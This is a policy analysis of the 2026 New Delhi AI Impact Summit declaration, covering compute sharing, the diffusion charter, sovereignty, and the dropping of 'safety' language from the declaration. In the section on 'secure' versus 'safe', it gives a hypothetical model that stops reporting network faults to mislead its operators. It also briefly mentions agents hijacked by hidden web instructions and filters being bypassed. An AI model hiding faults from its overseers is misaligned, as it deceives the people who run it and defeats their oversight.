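India offered a version of this model to other countries through MAITRI, a proposed platform for sharing computing power, data and models. Saurabh Garg, the Indian official who chaired the working group on AI resources, had earlier worked on the technology behind Aadhaar. In a summit session recorded in Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026), he described MAITRI as voluntary and modular, so countries could adopt the parts they wanted and adapt them. He said most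 of the countries his group consulted wanted agency in AI as well as access to it.

The comparison with DPI works better for data and models than for computing power. Countries can copy an open model without leaving less of it for others, much as they can copy the rules of a payment system. But a processor that is training one company's model is unavailable to other companies. Even with a common standard, someone has to buy more processors or decide who goes first.

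Shaun Seow, who runs a network of Asian philanthropies, told the session that the distance between India and Indonesia made it impractical for them to share computing power, because of delays of 50 to 100 milliseconds. Such delays are less of a problem for training a model overnight than for a live voice assistant, so his objection does not rule out every kind of sharing. Some countries also require companies to process data within their borders. Seow thought it more realistic for organisations in several countries to combine their demand and negotiate lower prices with cloud companies.

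Shikoh Gitau, an African technology entrepreneur, presented an estimate of what such a platform might have to supply. She said Africa needed 2.5 million GPU hours a year and had access to about 5% of that. India's 38,000 processors, running continuously, could supply 2.5 million hours in less than three days. Either a small contribution would make a large difference to African researchers and start-ups, or the estimate counts only a narrow part of what the continent would use if the capacity existed, or both, since demand for a resource that few people have is hard to measure.

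Gitau also measured whether countries were ready to use more processors. Nigeria ranked first for demand because it had many internet users and strong online commerce, but it had problems with power supply and institutions. Martin Tisné, France's public-interest envoy for the Paris summit, warned of "white elephant" data centres that would be underused for lack of suitable data, models or skills. He wanted more money for the open-source software that AI developers rely on, some of which volunteers maintain, and for ways to share data without exposing private information.

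Data may be the harder gap to close. In another session, a speaker said that high-income countries held over 80% of the world's datasets and that less than 2% represented sub-Saharan Africa, according to Digital Watch's *The Foundation of AI Democratizing Compute Data Infrastructure*. Excluding South Africa, the region's share was close to zero. Garg argued in the same session that countries might acquire infrastructure over time and should concentrate on open models and AI literacy.

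The declaration leaves out almost all of this design, including any mention of digital public infrastructure (DPI), Aadhaar, UPI or MAITRI. The nearest passage calls "robust digital infrastructure and meaningful and affordable connectivity" prerequisites for using AI. That wording could describe a privately owned mobile network as easily as a public payment system. India therefore spread the DPI idea abroad mainly through its working groups and partnerships, without an endorsement from the countries that signed the declaration.

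### The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI

The Charter is the summit's main text on access to the resources for building AI. The declaration describes it as a voluntary, non-binding framework that respects national laws and has three purposes: to promote access to "foundational AI resources", to support innovation that suits local needs, and to make countries' AI ecosystems more resilient.

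Kavita Bhatia, chief operating officer of the IndiaAI Mission, and a co-author explained the idea behind "democratic diffusion" in an op-ed. The Statesman's *India AI Summit pushes ‘democratic diffusion’ of technology* reports that they contrasted the diffusion of AI capabilities with the concentration of resources. "Democratic" here refers to how widely people hold those capabilities, which does not by itself give citizens a vote on how they are used.

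"Diffusion" is just as vague. *India the Olympics of AI*, from Harvard's Ash Center, a research centre on democratic governance, points out that it could mean the number of people using AI tools, the number of local entrepreneurs building on them, or the share of the economy where they are present. These measures can move in different directions. If every shop in a country adopted the same foreign chatbot, the number of users would rise, but the number of local builders might not.

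Vilas Dhar, president of a foundation that funds public-interest AI, made a sharper objection in the session with Garg and Gitau. He compared diffusion to trickle-down economics, the belief that wealth at the top eventually reaches everyone else. He argued that institutions would have to intervene because technology concentrated in a few places would not spread its benefits unaided. The Charter's supporters could answer that it exists for this purpose, but it is voluntary and can do little unless its members contribute.

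The Charter also had fewer supporters than the declaration's long list of endorsers suggests. Signatories to the declaration only took note of the Charter, which does not make them members. An early count found 22 supporting countries and international institutions, and Singh and colleagues counted 25 by the end of April.

No government promised money for the Charter in the declaration. In New Delhi, UN Secretary-General Guterres called for a separate $3 billion fund to pay for skills, data, affordable computing power and local AI ecosystems in developing countries. According to South Centre, he had already proposed the idea in a 2025 report as a way to guarantee every country a minimum AI capacity. The fund would be a better answer than the Charter to the question of who pays, but Guterres was still asking for contributions and did not announce any.

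Other institutions have since taken up parts of the same work. In September 2026 the Gates Foundation, which is private and not a summit member, committed $1 billion to building and delivering equitable AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Gates Foundation commits $1 billion to help build and deliver equitable AI* (2026).

In October, India took part in a workshop with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies. India is one of ten pilot countries in the programme, alongside partners from Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Gulf. It offered them its experience with shared computing, open datasets and DPI, according to IANS's *India partners as pilot country with ITU to bridge AI gap* (2026). Participants discussed what they would need from an "AI sandbox", a controlled setting for testing a system's fairness, robustness and safety before wider use.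 This was closer to the practical help that the Charter's supporters had in mind, though it was still limited to workshops and planning.

### The Global AI Impact Commons

The Commons deals with a later stage, when an AI service has already helped people in one place. It is an online collection of case studies, which its organisers call impact stories. The working group behind it wanted to overcome "capacity gaps, fragmented knowledge-sharing, interoperability, and incentive alignment", according to IndiaAI's *AI for Economic Growth & Social Good*. The collection is voluntary, like the Charter, and opened with more than 80 stories.

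Each entry follows the same format. It describes the problem and the AI system, lists the outcomes, partners and measures of impact, and gives the technical, financial and human resources that a successful launch required. A health ministry could use the entries to compare two diagnostic tools and check whether it had the staff and connections to run either. Singh and colleagues hope this will help projects escape "pilot purgatory", in which a system does well in a trial but never expands.

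Adalat AI, whose software transcribes proceedings in Indian courtrooms, shows how the method is supposed to work. The reasoning in its entry has four steps:

1. Courts in India have backlogs, and the work of producing records takes up the time of judges and their staff.
2. Software that transcribes proceedings can reduce this administrative work.
3. The software needs only modest resources, so courts with small budgets could run it.
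4. Some African countries share India's common-law history, so their courts work in similar ways and could use it too.

By April 2026 Adalat AI was running pilots in Africa. A court official there could learn from India's experience before buying anything and would have a list of requirements to check. This is impact as the organisers meant it, and the software did not have to come from a frontier laboratory to be useful.

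The last step is the weakest. Senegal and Mozambique, which both endorsed the declaration, inherited civil-law systems from France and Portugal, so the argument from legal history covers only part of the continent. Language is another obstacle, because Africa has more than 2,000 documented languages, and software that transcribes Indian-accented English or Hindi accurately may fail with a witness in a rural African court. Such a mistake could be serious, since a judge may later rely on the transcript to decide what the witness said.

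Faster transcription may not lead to faster judgments, because cases also wait for lawyers, witnesses and judges. Saving hours of typing would still be a benefit, but a smaller one than shortening cases. To measure the effect on justice, a pilot would need to compare how long cases took, and how often staff had to correct the record, in courts with and without the software.

A more general problem is that the Commons collects systems that have already produced benefits, so readers cannot tell how many similar projects failed. Singh and colleagues propose adding failures, including systems that harmed users or that their operators shut down. Carnegie India helped build the Commons, which gives their suggestion some weight but also gives them a reason to judge the project kindly.

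They identify maintenance as the main practical difficulty. Someone has to verify submissions, update old entries and keep the measures consistent. In April they were still calling for a permanent institutional home and stable funding. They thought that without these the collection could become an unreliable archive.

The word "commons" drew a separate objection. In *What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means*, Chandrasekhar and Ávila (2026) argue that a library of reusable material is a commons only if contributors share in decisions about its use and receive some of the value. They warn that without such rules, small countries could spend money on open data and software that large AI companies then use for free, which they call "commonswashing". The danger is smaller for the Commons, which mostly holds descriptions of projects, than for the shared datasets and models that MAITRI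 would offer.

### Languages and the people who speak them

India's main language programme, Bhashini, has built open datasets in dozens of Indian languages. Speakers contribute language data through an initiative called Bhasha Daan. At the summit, Bhashini and Current AI, an organisation that Tisné founded, showed a prototype of an open-source handheld device that recognises objects and answers spoken questions in several languages. The device combined India's language work with the public-interest agenda from Paris.

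The usual argument for such programmes is fairness, and Charukeshi Bhatt's essay for the Carnegie India collection adds an argument about quality. A model trained on a few languages may answer fluently in another language but rely on assumptions from the languages it handles best. The error is hard to notice because the answer sounds right, and a farmer asking about a local crop or a tenant asking about local law may have no way to check it.

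More data does not always solve this. Bhatt cites ethnographic research in Africa in which native speakers found the digitised version of their language alien because developers had taken it largely from government documents and legislation. Some languages have several writing systems or none, and tone can change the meaning of a word, which matters for voice-based services.

She therefore wants communities involved before anyone assembles a dataset. Local language centres could bring together speakers, teachers and specialists to record everyday usage, and developers could pay contributors over the long term as skilled workers. Masakhane, an African research network, already builds language tools with native speakers. This idea of inclusion demands more than testing a finished model in more languages, which is what companies promised in New Delhi. It is also slower and more expensive, and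 a company may see little profit in a language with few speakers.

### Sovereignty in India, France and the United States

AI sovereignty means a country's control over the AI it depends on. The declaration mentions only "respecting national sovereignty", which doesn't commit its signatories to any particular kind of control.

For India, sovereignty has meant building capacity at home, from processors and data centres to models in Indian languages. Singh and colleagues report that India produces nearly 20% of the world's data but has only about 3% of its data-centre capacity. Domestic data centres put more of the equipment under Indian law. But much of the new capacity serves foreign companies, and the 2026–27 budget gave cloud providers that use Indian infrastructure a long-term tax holiday. India can regulate Google's data centre in Visakhapatnam, for example, but Google can still decide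 what its own models do.

The Ash Center describes sovereignty as the focal point of the Paris summit and diffusion as the focal point of New Delhi's. The French-backed work closest to the subject emphasised openness and accountability. France, India, Kenya, Nigeria and six other countries adopted a charter on AI in the public interest at the Paris summit, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Paris Charter on Artificial Intelligence in the public interest was adopted*. They called for open public goods, democratic participation and safeguards against harm. Under this approach, a country gains control by being able to inspect, change and share the tools it uses, even if it did not build them. Tisné's warning about idle data centres follows the same reasoning.

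The United States has offered countries a place in a supply network it organises. India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure critical minerals and cooperate on AI infrastructure. Singh and colleagues call this a good start for a country that needs bargaining power. Chandrasekhar and Ávila see it as part of a pattern in which developing countries offer minerals, land and access to their populations and help others expand their AI businesses. The two views differ mainly on what India can get in return.

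The United Arab Emirates was another partner for India. An editorial in The National (2026), an Emirati newspaper, praised infrastructure that would let countries develop and govern their own technology instead of licensing it from abroad. But if Indian and Emirati companies built and controlled a system, it would still be foreign technology to any other country that used it.

### Whether dependent access counts as inclusion

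India's public processors show how difficult independence is. The government decides who may use them and at what price, but it relies on American export decisions for the chips. ORF America suggests that the United States could help by recertifying partly used GPUs for export to India. India would still need American approval to expand a programme it describes as sovereign.

Almost no country is completely independent in AI. Even American chip designers depend on factories in Taiwan. A more useful test is what would happen if a supplier raised its prices, changed a model or withdrew. A court that transcribes hearings with replaceable software would lose some time, but a government that had built its benefits system around one company's closed model might be unable to run the service or explain its decisions.

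Countries at the frontier also have security reasons to restrict access. *Voice and Access in AI* discusses how dual-use capabilities, which can serve both civilian and harmful purposes, encourage these countries to limit what others receive. It considers arrangements ranging from building domestic models to structured access, in which users work with a model under conditions its provider sets. Structured access can reduce misuse but leaves the provider in control. Developing countries would have a stronger position if they helped write the conditions, so here a voice in frontier safety would also improve their access.

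Konark Bhandari, another contributor to the Carnegie India collection, recommends that India build bargaining power rather than attempt a "sovereignty moonshot". India cannot soon make the most advanced chips, but it could become important in assembling, testing and packaging central processors, which data centres increasingly need for running models. Supplying a necessary component would give India something to offer when it negotiates for chips it cannot make. The plan is realistic for a country with India's market and $10 billion in committed semiconductor investment. It offers little to Gambia or Fiji, which endorsed the same declaration and would need to bargain as part of a group.

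Dependent access can still improve lives, for example when a person gets legal or medical help from an imported model. It meets the goal of reaching people with services, but it does not give the governments Garg consulted what they wanted, some control over the technology. In a commentary for Brookings, Alanoca and Okolo argue that control depends on the ability to audit, and that sovereignty becomes a marketing opportunity if governments build critical infrastructure on proprietary systems they cannot examine. Creative Commons, which publishes widely used open licences, also warned after the summit that sovereignty could become "a commercial product rather than a public capacity".

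Local control does not ensure that local people benefit either. Singh and colleagues report that most Indian data centres are in water-stressed cities, and that the centres' water use may grow from 150 billion litres in 2025 to 358 billion by 2030. India has no national policy on building and running data centres, and its environmental rules do not explicitly require a full impact assessment for them. Households that compete with a data centre for groundwater are harmed by the pursuit of national sovereignty, and they have had little say in it.

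### Civil society, workers and human rights

Critics made this complaint about the summit as a whole. Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues had called a month earlier for a "people-centered alternative", describing each summit as a struggle between the host's ambitions, its political constraints and the AI industry. IT for Change's *AI Governance from the South* (2026), a brief from an Indian digital-rights organisation, argues that AI is entering public services and workplaces in developing countries under conditions of dependency, in which advanced economies make most of the decisions about its design and communities elsewhere bear many of the consequences. A Deccan Herald opinion article, *AI summit democratisation must mean power not just access*, suggested as a remedy that the government could extend two existing practices to AI. Indian citizens can use the Right to Information Act to examine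 official decisions, and they take part in "social audits" of public employment schemes.

The strongest complaints about the event itself concern who spoke and when. Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office, welcomed New Delhi's being the first of the summits to admit people without an invitation. But she noted that civil society groups had no part in the main discussions on the fourth day, when the heads of large technology companies attended. The summit also overlapped with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. Nelson spoke on the summit's only all-women panel, which the organisers put in a distant room for the last session of the last day.

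The South Centre brief is much more favourable, finding that the summit's strength was its inclusivity and the platform it gave to voices from the Global South. Both accounts can be right, because the exhibition and side sessions were open to an unusually large public, while company executives and heads of government had the best access to the sessions that attracted most attention. The headcount of 600,000 is good evidence that the public was interested, but poor evidence of how much influence it had.

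The texts support the critics on human rights. The declaration does not contain the phrase "human rights", whereas the Paris statement a year earlier included human rights in its agenda. The signatories refer to a "multistakeholder approach", but they give civil society no specific role in carrying out the summit's initiatives. They also provide no way for someone harmed by an AI system to complain or obtain compensation.

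Workers received somewhat more attention. The declaration's section on human capital covers skills, vocational training and AI literacy, and a separate playbook, produced with the International Labour Organization, contains advice for governments on helping workers through the transition to AI. Training can help workers whose jobs change, but it gives them no say in whether an employer introduces an AI system. The declaration has nothing on bargaining, surveillance at work or the pay of people who label training data.

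Chandrasekhar and Ávila object to the idea of literacy behind these measures. They argue that most AI training presents the current technology as the only possible path and teaches people to adapt to it. They would also teach officials and citizens to compare alternatives, test them and decide when a system is not worth adopting. Refusing a system would then be a legitimate result of inclusion, which is hard to reconcile with a summit whose main measure of success was wider use.

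## What the New Delhi declaration says in place of "safety"

One of the summit's seven working groups was called "Safe and Trusted AI", but the matching section of the declaration is headed "Secure and Trusted AI". Neither "safe" nor "safety" appears in the text that India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published, though all three earlier summits had used both words. The change could be a matter of style, since diplomats often swap one approving adjective for another, but it could also narrow the subject.

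### Safe, secure, trustworthy and robust

The signatories call for "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" but don't define any of the three adjectives. People who build and test AI use these words, and "safe", with overlapping meanings that exclude different cases.

| Word | Usual meaning | A case it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | The system does not cause unacceptable harm, through accident, misuse or its own behaviour | A harmless weather model that thieves can easily copy |
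| Secure | Outsiders cannot steal it, tamper with it or take control of it | A well-guarded model that pursues a harmful goal |
| Robust | It keeps working when conditions change or people try to confuse it | A model that explains how to make a poison, however the user phrases the question |
| Trustworthy | People have good reasons to rely on it, such as accuracy, fairness and openness about its limits | An accurate and fair research assistant that also helps someone plan a cyberattack |

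The gap between "secure" and "safe" is the most important for frontier AI. Suppose an electricity company trains a model to reduce the number of faults on its network, and the model learns to stop reporting them. The model may be secure, in that nobody outside the company can copy it or change its instructions, but it is still misleading the people who run it. In Seoul, ministers called this kind of problem "misalignment" and listed deception among the ways a model might evade human oversight.

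A reader could take "trustworthy" to include safety, but earlier signatories named safety separately. At Bletchley Park they wanted AI to be trustworthy and safe, and in Seoul the usual phrase was "safe, secure and trustworthy". The New Delhi heading uses "trusted", which is even weaker than "trustworthy" because people can trust a system that does not deserve it.

"Security" also has a wider sense, as in national security. In the Carnegie India collection by Singh and colleagues, Tejas Bharadwaj notes that the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and that such institutes now test models for cyber and biological threats. If the New Delhi signatories meant the word in this wider sense, their phrase covers many of the feared misuses of frontier models. It still fits poorly with a system that escapes human control without an attacker.

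The Seoul Ministerial Statement, which India signed in 2024, used the phrase "safety and security" four times. The New Delhi declaration dropped "safety" from that pair. Bharadwaj argues that India broadened the earlier focus on safety to include security, but security was already on the agenda by 2024.

### The passage clause by clause

The "Secure and Trusted AI" section has three sentences and about 100 words. In the first, the signatories describe secure, trustworthy and robust AI as "foundational to building trust and maximizing societal and economic benefits". This reasoning suits a summit about impact, because people use systems they trust and the benefits come from use. But a danger that users never see does not reduce their trust. Millions of people could be satisfied with a model that also helps a few others make a pathogen. The Bletchley signatories had based their caution on the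 possibility of catastrophic harm, which can occur whether or not the public trusts AI.

The second sentence begins by saying that a deeper understanding of "the potential security aspects remains important". This closely follows the Bletchley Declaration, in which countries affirmed that deepening their understanding of "these potential risks and of actions to address them is especially urgent". The New Delhi text replaces "risks" with "security aspects" and "especially urgent" with "remains important", and it omits the actions. The new phrase is awkward because aspects are not normally called potential. It reads as though an earlier draft said "risks", although no published draft confirms this.

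The signatories then recognise the importance of four things, the first of which is "security in AI systems". This would cover protecting a model from theft, keeping bad data out of its training, and stopping attackers from hijacking an AI agent with instructions hidden on a web page. These are serious problems for a country that puts imported software into its courts and clinics, but they are mainly threats to the AI system itself, whereas frontier risk is mainly about the harm a system could cause.

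The next phrase is "industry-led voluntary measures". These would include a company's safety framework, which is its published plan for testing models and deciding when to add protections or stop. Such measures can be demanding, but a company can abandon them because it adopted them by choice. The Bletchley signatories said that frontier developers had a particularly strong responsibility for safety. In the Seoul Ministerial Statement, reproduced by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, governments also described their own role, which was to set up frameworks to manage risk and promote credible external evaluations of models that could pose severe risks. The New Delhi declaration gives neither companies nor governments a comparable responsibility.

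"The adoption of technical solutions" could refer to encryption, filters that block dangerous answers, or tests for deception. The New Delhi declaration gives no examples and does not specify who should adopt the solutions. Such tools can measure or reduce a danger, but someone still has to decide how much danger is too much. The thresholds that ministers planned in Seoul were meant to define that limit, and the New Delhi declaration has no equivalent.

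Only the last item, "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation while promoting the public interest", leaves room for law. Each government can decide what is appropriate, so the EU can apply the phrase to its AI Act and the United States to a policy with few rules. Bletchley's signatories also wanted a "pro-innovation" approach, but one that took account of AI's risks as well as its benefits. The New Delhi phrase mentions the public interest instead of the risks.

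A government that favours stricter rules could still cite the end of the sentence, which extends these frameworks throughout AI's lifecycle. That lifecycle includes training, so the phrase would support checks on a frontier model before its release, though it does not require them.

The third sentence recognises both the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools and benchmarks, and its guidance note. The section contains no commitment on frontier risk.

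Some news reports still read the declaration as addressing safety. MLex's *India AI summit declaration calls for democratizing AI resources, trustworthy tech* (2026) summarised a draft as calling for AI that is "safe and trustworthy". The AFP news agency's report, carried in Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026), described a cautious tone on risks ranging from misinformation and surveillance to new pathogens, none of which appear in the declaration. The phrase "security aspects" is vague enough to allow this reading, so a government that wants to discuss pathogens at a later summit can argue that it covers them, though another government can disagree.

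### What the verbs commit anyone to

The verbs in a non-binding text are the best guide to how much its signatories were willing to promise. The New Delhi signatories "take note" of something six times, usually one of the summit's own products, such as the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI or the Global AI Impact Commons. In United Nations practice, taking note of something acknowledges that it exists but implies neither approval nor disapproval.

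"Recognize" also appears six times, and is slightly more favourable. The signatories recognise the importance of security, which no government would dispute, and "the development of" the Trusted AI Commons, which means they agree that people are developing it. The strongest use is in the section on energy and resources, where they recognise that a set of voluntary principles "would guide us" towards resilient and efficient AI, but they name no such principles for security.

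The New Delhi declaration uses the word "committed" once, near the end, where the signatories "remain committed to advancing our shared aspirations". They look forward to turning these aspirations into concrete actions but list no actions or dates. In the preamble, they say they will work to foster a shared understanding of how AI could serve humanity. The Bletchley signatories used "resolve" four times, promising to work together on safe AI, intensify their cooperation on frontier risks, support an international network of safety research and keep a global dialogue going. Those promises were modest, but people could later check whether governments had kept them.

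"Voluntary" appears ten times in the declaration, three times followed by "non-binding". Eight of the uses describe particular products of the summit, one describes industry-led measures, and one describes guidelines and principles in general. The repetition doesn't change the declaration's legal force, since the Bletchley declaration was equally non-binding and never used the word. It is better evidence that some governments worried that a platform or a set of principles might become an obligation.

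The New Delhi declaration also does not mention any earlier summit, although the texts from Seoul and Paris did. It refers only to "existing international and other initiatives". Nobody withdrew the earlier undertakings, so they still stand, but someone who read only this declaration would not learn of them.

### Counting the words

In his essay, Bharadwaj counts references to AI safety in one declaration from each summit and finds 15 at Bletchley, 14 in Seoul, six in Paris and none in New Delhi. He seems to have counted every use of "safe" or "safety", because the phrase "AI safety" appears only four times in the Bletchley text. He leaves out the Seoul Ministerial Statement.

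The figures below cover only the body of each text, not its title, headings or list of signatories. "Safe" and "safety" count only as whole words, which excludes "safeguards". For the other words, plurals and compounds also count, such as "risks", "risk-based" and "harmful". The texts come from the websites of the UK government (Bletchley and the Seoul leaders), the Australian department (the Seoul ministers), the Prime Minister of Canada (Paris) and the Indian foreign ministry (New Delhi).

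| Text | Safe, safety | Risk | Frontier | Harm | Rights | Voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 15 | 18 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders) | 12 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 25 | 22 | 13 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Paris Statement | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| New Delhi declaration | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The count for the Seoul leaders' text is two lower than Bharadwaj's, but adding the title and the word "safeguards" removes the difference. Including the ministerial statement changes the pattern more. Bharadwaj's figures fall from summit to summit, but the ministers in Seoul used the language of safety and risk more than anyone had at Bletchley. The steep drop came in Paris and began the change that India completed. In the Paris text, "frontier" disappeared and "risk" appeared only once, in a sentence about information integrity.

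The New Delhi text is longer than the Seoul leaders' declaration, so length does not explain the zeros. But the counts can still mislead, because they include unrelated uses of the word and do not separate titles from promises. Two of the 25 uses in the ministerial statement have nothing to do with AI safety: one refers to social safety nets and the other to disasters and accidents. One of the six in Paris is part of the name of the Bletchley summit.

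A zero in the table can also mislead. The Seoul ministerial statement never uses the word "harm", yet it describes models that could help people make chemical and biological weapons. For the New Delhi declaration, though, the zeros do reflect a missing subject. The declaration does not mention misuse, threats, weapons, testing, human oversight or accountability. The only drawback of AI that it describes plainly is the growing demand for energy, infrastructure and natural resources.

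Indian officials still talked about safety. At the summit, Vaishnaw called for collective solutions to reduce AI's risks and wanted "human safety and dignity" at the heart of the technology, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. In July, Kirti Vardhan Singh, a minister of state for external affairs, told a United Nations meeting in Geneva that India remained committed to an AI future that was "safe, secure, trustworthy, and inclusive", as IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026) reported. Indian ministers were evidently comfortable with the word, so a national dislike of it does not explain its absence from the declaration.

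### The drafting record

The European Union's files are the best public record of how the text developed, although they cover only one participant's side. On 15 January the secretariat of the Council, where EU governments meet, prepared a note on the European Commission's intention to enter discussions on a declaration. A working party on telecommunications was due to consider the note a week later, according to the Austrian Parliament's *Commission's intention to enter into discussions* (2026).

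The working party had a complete text by 10 February, six days before the summit opened. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is almost identical to the final declaration. Editors later changed "complimentarily" to "complementarity" and "work to fostering" to "work to foster". They also altered one American spelling, added a comma in the section on science and removed a blank left for the number of countries. They did not change "Secure and Trusted AI", which still contains the slip "the AI's lifecycle".

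EU governments then moved quickly. A paper dated 12 February proposed approval in writing, and the Austrian Parliament's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026) links it to a meeting of ambassadors on 18 February. The next day, the secretariat sent governments the same wording, including its errors, in the Council of the EU's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026).

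So if anyone succeeded in changing the language on safety, they did so before 10 February. Governments may have asked for changes after that, without success. Officials had already settled the passage on AI risk when leaders and ministers spoke about the subject in New Delhi.

The secretariat called the text of 10 February "revised", so there was at least one earlier version, but none appears to be public. Only such a draft could show whether "safety" was ever in the declaration. Some indirect evidence suggests that it was, or at least that India had expected it to be. The working group was called "Safe and Trusted AI" until the summit. According to Bharadwaj, that group had proposed an "AI Safety Commons", whereas the signatories recognised a "Trusted AI Commons". Another working group's title lost the word "inclusion" in the same way. Two such changes seem more likely to have come from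 negotiation than from chance, but they do not show who asked for them.

Bharadwaj writes that India stayed committed to discussing AI safety, especially with other developing countries, but did not push to include it in the declaration. India may have given up the word "safety" to win signatures, or it may not have cared much about keeping it.

Few people outside government had a chance to object. The Council restricted circulation of its copies, and TIME reported on 20 February that few details of the declaration were available. But before the Paris summit, critics had a leaked draft to work from.

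### The list of endorsers

Published counts of the declaration's signatories range from 86 to 94, mainly because countries kept joining. Vaishnaw had expected at least 70. India's government then postponed the release from Friday to Saturday, 21 February, to gather more. That day, Daily Sabah (2026) reported 86 countries and two international organisations, or 88 in total.

Two days later, Sharma's *The India AI Impact Summit, Beyond the Headlines* (2026) gave a total of 89. NeGD's *More countries join the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, an Indian government notice, announced the additions without naming them, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* put the total at 91. The foreign ministry's list now has 92 entries: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN agency that finances farming in poor rural areas. If the two organisations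 in the first total were also the EU and IFAD, four countries joined after the release. The table in Bharadwaj's essay gives 92 countries plus the EU and IFAD, so it counts the two organisations twice.

The list of endorsers is by far the longest in the series. It includes China, the United States and Britain, as well as Russia, which had not endorsed any of the earlier declarations. Seven countries that signed in Paris are missing, including South Africa, Thailand and Uruguay. Of the countries that signed at Bletchley Park or in Seoul, only Nigeria and Türkiye are absent. Almost every government that had signed a warning about severe frontier risk therefore also endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which contains no such warning.

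### Breadth against content

Lokendra Sharma, writing for the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy school, argues that getting 89 parties to agree inevitably made the declaration's seven sections broad and generic. He still values the signatories' support for involving companies, researchers and civil society as well as governments, their interest in open-source AI and its wide diffusion, and the presence of rivals among them. Iran and Israel are both signatories, as are Russia and Ukraine.

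Few other documents on any subject have all four of those signatures, and the agreement might make it easier to bring the same governments together again. But Sharma's trade-off is not as fixed as it sounds. At Bletchley Park, 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on a text with 18 references to risk. That group was smaller and did not include Russia, and several of the governments have since changed. Still, the Bletchley agreement shows that rival powers can endorse strong language about frontier AI when their leaders want to, and that a host can include the subject and still get both Washington and Beijing to sign.

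Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, told AFP that the declaration was "another round of generic voluntary promises", and that the breadth of support, especially from the United States, showed that the AI industry approved of its agenda. The first charge fits the text, but the second goes further than the evidence, because a government with no AI industry to protect could sign for the sake of the Charter or good relations with India. The American signature does show that the administration found nothing intolerable in the declaration. Kratsios had said the day before its release, "We totally reject global governance of AI."

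The European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) meanwhile linked the EU's endorsement of the same text to strengthening global AI governance. The word "governance" does not appear in the declaration, so the two sides did not have to settle their disagreement.

DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026) called the declaration a bold start "with gaping silences" and left open whether it would influence the UN's talks on AI or become a ceremonial footnote to them. A text can influence later negotiations only if it contains wording that negotiators want to reuse. The New Delhi declaration has some on access to AI resources, but for frontier risk negotiators would do better to return to the Seoul Ministerial Statement.

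The computer scientist Stuart Russell mildly defended the outcome. He told AFP that the commitments were "not completely inconsequential" and that the most important thing was "that there are any commitments at all". He wanted countries to build on these voluntary agreements until they had binding laws to protect people from unacceptable risks. His hope is reasonable, because international law has sometimes grown from loose declarations into treaties. But that process usually starts from a promise that governments can make more precise and then enforce, and the declaration has no such promise about dangerous AI. Russell's word "commitments" better fits the voluntary pledges that AI companies made at the same summit.

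## What AI companies promised in Seoul and in New Delhi

Sixteen AI companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and a smaller group agreed to the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments on 19 February 2026. Seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to both. The commitments are voluntary, so a company that breaks one mainly risks its reputation, and even that risk is small if nobody outside the company can tell that it did.

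### What makes a commitment testable

Outsiders can test a commitment that has a named party, a specific act, a deadline, and a result that would count as a breach. "This company will publish its test results by 1 March" has all four, because anyone can look for the results on 2 March, while "The industry will take safety seriously" has none. Some promises apply indefinitely, such as a promise never to release a model above a certain level of danger. For these, each new release acts as the deadline.

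Precise promises make failures easier to spot, though they do not make companies comply. At the Bletchley summit, four leading developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). Journalists could report the failure because they knew which companies had made the promise and what it required.

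Whether a promise can be tested also doesn't show how important it is, since a company can keep a precise promise that hardly matters or make a vital one too vague to check.

### The Seoul commitments

Each company that signed in Seoul promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, which France held in February 2025. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy, also sets out what a company would do with its models:

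1. Assess the risks throughout a model's life, including before release and, where appropriate, before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which the risks would be intolerable without adequate protections, and monitor how close each model comes to them.
3. Explain how it would keep risks below the thresholds, for example by changing a model's behaviour or by guarding its weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need in order to copy it.
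4. Decide in advance what it would do if a model reached a threshold.

The companies' most demanding promise, under the fourth point, was that "in the extreme" they would not develop or deploy a model at all if no protections could keep its risks below the thresholds. Including development matters because thieves could steal a dangerous model, or its developer could lose control of it, before any customer had used it.

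The promise to publish a framework passes all four parts of the test. The companies are named, anyone can check whether the document exists, and the deadline was the Paris summit. The promise to stop is harder to test because each company sets its own thresholds and judges its own models against them. For example, a company might decide that it would be intolerable for a model to give a beginner real help in making a pathogen. Its tests show that a new model can do this, so it adds filters, concludes that the remaining risk is acceptable, and releases the model. If an outside laboratory then gets past the filters, the company can reply that it kept its promise, which was to go ahead only if it *assessed* the risk as low enough.

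To limit this problem, the signatories wrote that it should be possible to assess whether a company has breached a threshold, and that companies should define thresholds with input from trusted actors, including their home governments as appropriate. They also promised to explain how they chose the thresholds and to give examples of situations where the risk would be intolerable. A company that published only a general statement of concern would fall short of these commitments. But no outside body has to approve the thresholds, so a company could set them very high and keep its promises while taking large risks.

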